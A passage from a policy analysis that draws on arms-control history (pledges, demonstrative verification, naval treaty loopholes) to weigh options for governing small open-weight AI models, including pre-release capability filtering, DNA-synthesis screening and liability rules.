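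| Visible fulfilment | Mostly, through seismic monitoring | Partly | Publication is visible, but private sharing is not |

A pledge about small models is weak on reversibility, because a developer that promised to withhold a model could release it in an afternoon, and nobody could then undo the release.

China would also give up more than the United States under the pledge. Many Chinese developers win users by publishing their models' weights, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to theirs. If the United States promised not to publish powerful models and invited China to do the same, Chinese officials could object much as Reagan did in 1985, because the Americans would be giving up something they hardly used.

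A narrower pledge would have a better chance. In October 2026 China published draft rules that would ban exports of AI technology for generating and altering malware, and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The draft mentions the risk to critical infrastructure and core government systems, which also worries American officials. The United States could respond with a similar rule. The two governments would still have to decide whether publishing a general model that can write malware counts as exporting such technology.

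Companies could make pledges too. In an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, Sarah Erickson describes the 2022 American pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests. Fifty-four companies in 17 countries endorsed it, though the other major space powers have not reciprocated. Company support would matter more for AI, because private developers hold most of the models. In the same annex, Tong Zhao suggests letting countries outside the main rivalry propose such measures, since Russia and China now tend to reject anything the United States proposes.

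An unanswered pledge can still do some good. The 1985 halt helped revive talks on testing, which led to a joint verification experiment in 1988 and the ratification of two older testing treaties in 1990. Nixon's renunciation helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention. But a pledge can lead to a treaty and still fail to stop the weapons. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme.

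### Demonstrating compliance without inspectors

A government might be able to prove that it is keeping a pledge even without inspections. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), another UNIDIR study, calls this "demonstrative verification". The government announces a precise commitment and a written procedure for testing it, then carries out the procedure in a way that outsiders can check, for instance with commercial satellite images.

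Their most detailed example is a country that has 300 missile silos and promises to load no more than 100. It would work like this:

1. The country publishes the locations of all 300 silos.
2. It draws up a secret list of 200 empty silos and publishes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each entry. The hashes don't reveal which silos are empty, but the country can't change the list later without being caught.
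3. Every six months, a public source of random numbers, such as a lottery draw, selects two entries. The country reveals both, and a further random choice picks one of the two silos.
4. The next day, the country opens that silo while satellites photograph it.

Suppose the country has really loaded 150 silos. At least 50 of the 200 on its "empty" list must then contain missiles, so each demonstration has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing it. Over two years, or four demonstrations, the chance is:

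1 − 0.75^4 ≈ 68 per cent

After ten years, the country would have opened only 20 silos, so it would have given away little about the rest.

Patton and Podvig also suggest a way to monitor stored nuclear weapons, which would include most tactical ones. A country could put barriers outside a storage bunker and fit them with metal reflectors that show up clearly in radar satellite images. If someone moved the barriers to take weapons out, the image would change. An unchanged image could show that nothing had left through the door, but not how many warheads were inside.

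Openness can sometimes replace a special verification procedure. Patton and Podvig say it is certain that the United States removed nuclear weapons from its surface ships after 1991, because anyone can follow its military planning and purchasing. They think Russia probably did the same but are much less sure, because its decisions are less open.

This method couldn't show that someone had no copies of a model. An empty silo is proof because a missile can't be in two places, but a model can be copied, so an empty hard drive doesn't rule out copies on other drives. The method might suit a narrower promise about what data went into a model. A developer could divide its training data into pieces, publish a hash of each, and then reveal the pieces selected by a random draw. If one piece in a hundred contained forbidden material, checking 300 random pieces would have a 95 per cent chance of finding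 some (1 − 0.99^300).

This would show that the listed data was clean, but not that the developer had used only that data. Outsiders could check for other data by repeating part of the training, one of the methods Baker and colleagues consider for large data centres. This would take less computing power for a small model. But the developer would have to expose some of its data and methods, and a developer that wanted to cheat would not volunteer.

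States can also refuse to look at what a rival offers to show them. In January 2019 Russia exhibited the missile that the United States said violated the INF Treaty. Washington and most of its allies seem to have ignored the event, as Dmitry Stefanovich recalls in another annex to Bidgood and Revill's study.

### Measures before release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can leave out what it doesn't want to spread. Moonshot did this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. It removed material about cyberattacks, but kept general programming material, in both the training text and the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

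Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

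The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but removed only about a sixth of the new version's potential gain over Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). A rival open-weight model scored higher and the best closed models were further ahead, so Moonshot achieved its stated aim, but it did not make the model harmless.

In July 2026 the American and British AI testing bodies published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which suggests how much ability remains. According to TechInformed, they found that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, if someone directed it and gave it access to the network. K3.1 Pro solves more than twice as many of Moonshot's tasks as K3.

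The filter probably had a limited effect because programming and hacking rely on much of the same knowledge. A model that can work out why a program crashes has much of the skill needed to exploit the crash, so Moonshot could remove more hacking skill only by giving up some of the programming skill that most of its users want.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a large open-weight model, so it is only indirect evidence about small ones. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as "3T-class", meaning it has about three trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill about 1.5 terabytes, more than forty times the memory of the best gaming graphics card. Filtering might work better on a small model, which stores fewer facts and may be less able to work out what is missing. But many small models learn from larger models' answers, which could reintroduce the missing material.

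Anyone can download the model and measure what it can do, but outsiders can't measure how much the filter removed, because only Moonshot has the more dangerous version, which it also has to protect from theft. Someone could also try to restore the missing skills with further training. This should take more work than removing a refusal, since they would have to assemble the data that Moonshot took out, but much of it is likely to be public.

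The main weakness of voluntary measures is competition. Moonshot gave up first place among open-weight models on its own test, but a company with less money or fewer scruples might not. Governments could require developers to test and filter before publication, which would affect established companies in their own countries but not anonymous groups or developers abroad. The requirement would also make defenders' work harder, because a model that is worse at exploiting flaws is often worse at finding them so they can be fixed.

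### Preparing for models that spread anyway

Governments could accept that capable small models will spread, and work to make those models less useful to attackers. According to The Decoder, AISI sees the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare in this way, but warns that open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Preparing for hacking mostly means repairing software. A company or public agency uses AI to search its programs for flaws, fixes them, and makes sure users install the fixes. According to AsiaOne, Moonshot argues that open-weight models help because they let more organisations inspect their own software, including neglected older systems. The official tests of Kimi K3 give some support to repairing software as a defence, since the model could attack only the weakly defended systems.

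If 95 per cent of a million hospital and office computers install a patch within a week, 50,000 are still vulnerable, and attackers can study the patch to find the flaw. Some equipment no longer has a manufacturer to patch it. A serious programme would therefore have to pay for staff and replacement equipment every year.

Governments can act against biological attacks at the point where an attacker needs a physical product. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. A consortium of manufacturers has done this voluntarily since 2009. Screening works the same way whether the customer learned what to order from a small model, a large model or a textbook, so it doesn't require finding the model.

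Screening is less effective if some manufacturers don't do it, because a determined buyer will look for them. Buyers can also split an order into short pieces or make the DNA in their own laboratory. AI may help to design a sequence that works like a dangerous one without resembling it. Governments could close some of these gaps by making screening compulsory, which would slow ordinary research and make it slightly more expensive. There are far fewer DNA manufacturers than gaming computers, so policing them is much easier than policing models.

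Liability law would make people pay for harm they could have prevented. A court might hold a developer responsible for publishing a model without testing it, or a company for ignoring a known flaw in its software. The threat of a lawsuit could improve behaviour without inspections, but only among people whom victims can identify and sue. After an attack with a small model, investigators might not learn which model the attacker used, let alone who had fine-tuned it. The developer might also be abroad or have no money.

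Strict liability for everything users do with a model would discourage small developers and universities more than large companies, which can afford lawyers and insurance. The EU's revised product liability rules of 2024 cover software but exempt free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. This exemption protects hobbyists, but it also covers some people who publish modified models.

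These defences are expensive and have to work against every model at once. But they are the only measures described here that would help after a dangerous small model had spread.

### The case against a formal exclusion

Stating openly that small models are outside an agreement could make matters worse. A government that let its companies publish a dangerous model could tell critics that the agreement allowed it. Developers might also put more effort into small models because nobody was restricting them.

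The history of arms control gives some support to both worries. The countries that signed the 1963 test ban said they hoped to end all nuclear tests, but the treaty did not cover underground ones. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing and continued testing underground until 1992, so the statement of intent evidently did little to discourage testing.

Naval limits are the clearest case of a treaty diverting effort to what it left unlimited. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted the number and total tonnage of battleships, but it limited only the size and guns of individual cruisers, not how many a country could have. The major naval powers then built cruisers up to the permitted size, and in 1930 several of them negotiated another treaty to limit cruisers as well.

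Other examples are less clear. The 1972 limits on missile launchers did not restrict warheads, and both superpowers went on to fit several warheads to each missile. But the United States had begun doing so in 1970, so the agreement did not start the practice. Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept chemical weapons, which Bidgood and Revill say his government considered more important, so the exclusion protected a weapon the government already wanted.

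Tactical nuclear weapons are the strongest counterexample to the idea that effort shifts to whatever a treaty leaves out. The strategic treaties didn't cover them, yet American and Russian stocks fell by thousands after 1991 because the governments no longer wanted so many. Effort seems to shift mainly when demand for the excluded thing is strong. Navies still wanted warships in the 1920s, and companies and the public want small AI models now.

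Much of that demand would exist without any agreement, because small models are cheap to run and keep private data on the user's own machine. A ban on large training runs would probably increase it. Companies that could no longer compete by training larger models would move their researchers to improving smaller ones, and the resulting methods would spread. The lowest limits would have the strongest effect because they would stop the most training.

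This is a better reason to draft an agreement carefully than to pretend it covers small models. If negotiators left small models out without comment, developers would have the same incentive, and the parties would have no set date for reviewing what had happened. Negotiators could state in the agreement that leaving small models out does not mean approving them, and that national laws may be stricter. They could also require governments to report how much capability small models had gained since the last review. Anyone could check those reports by downloading the published models.
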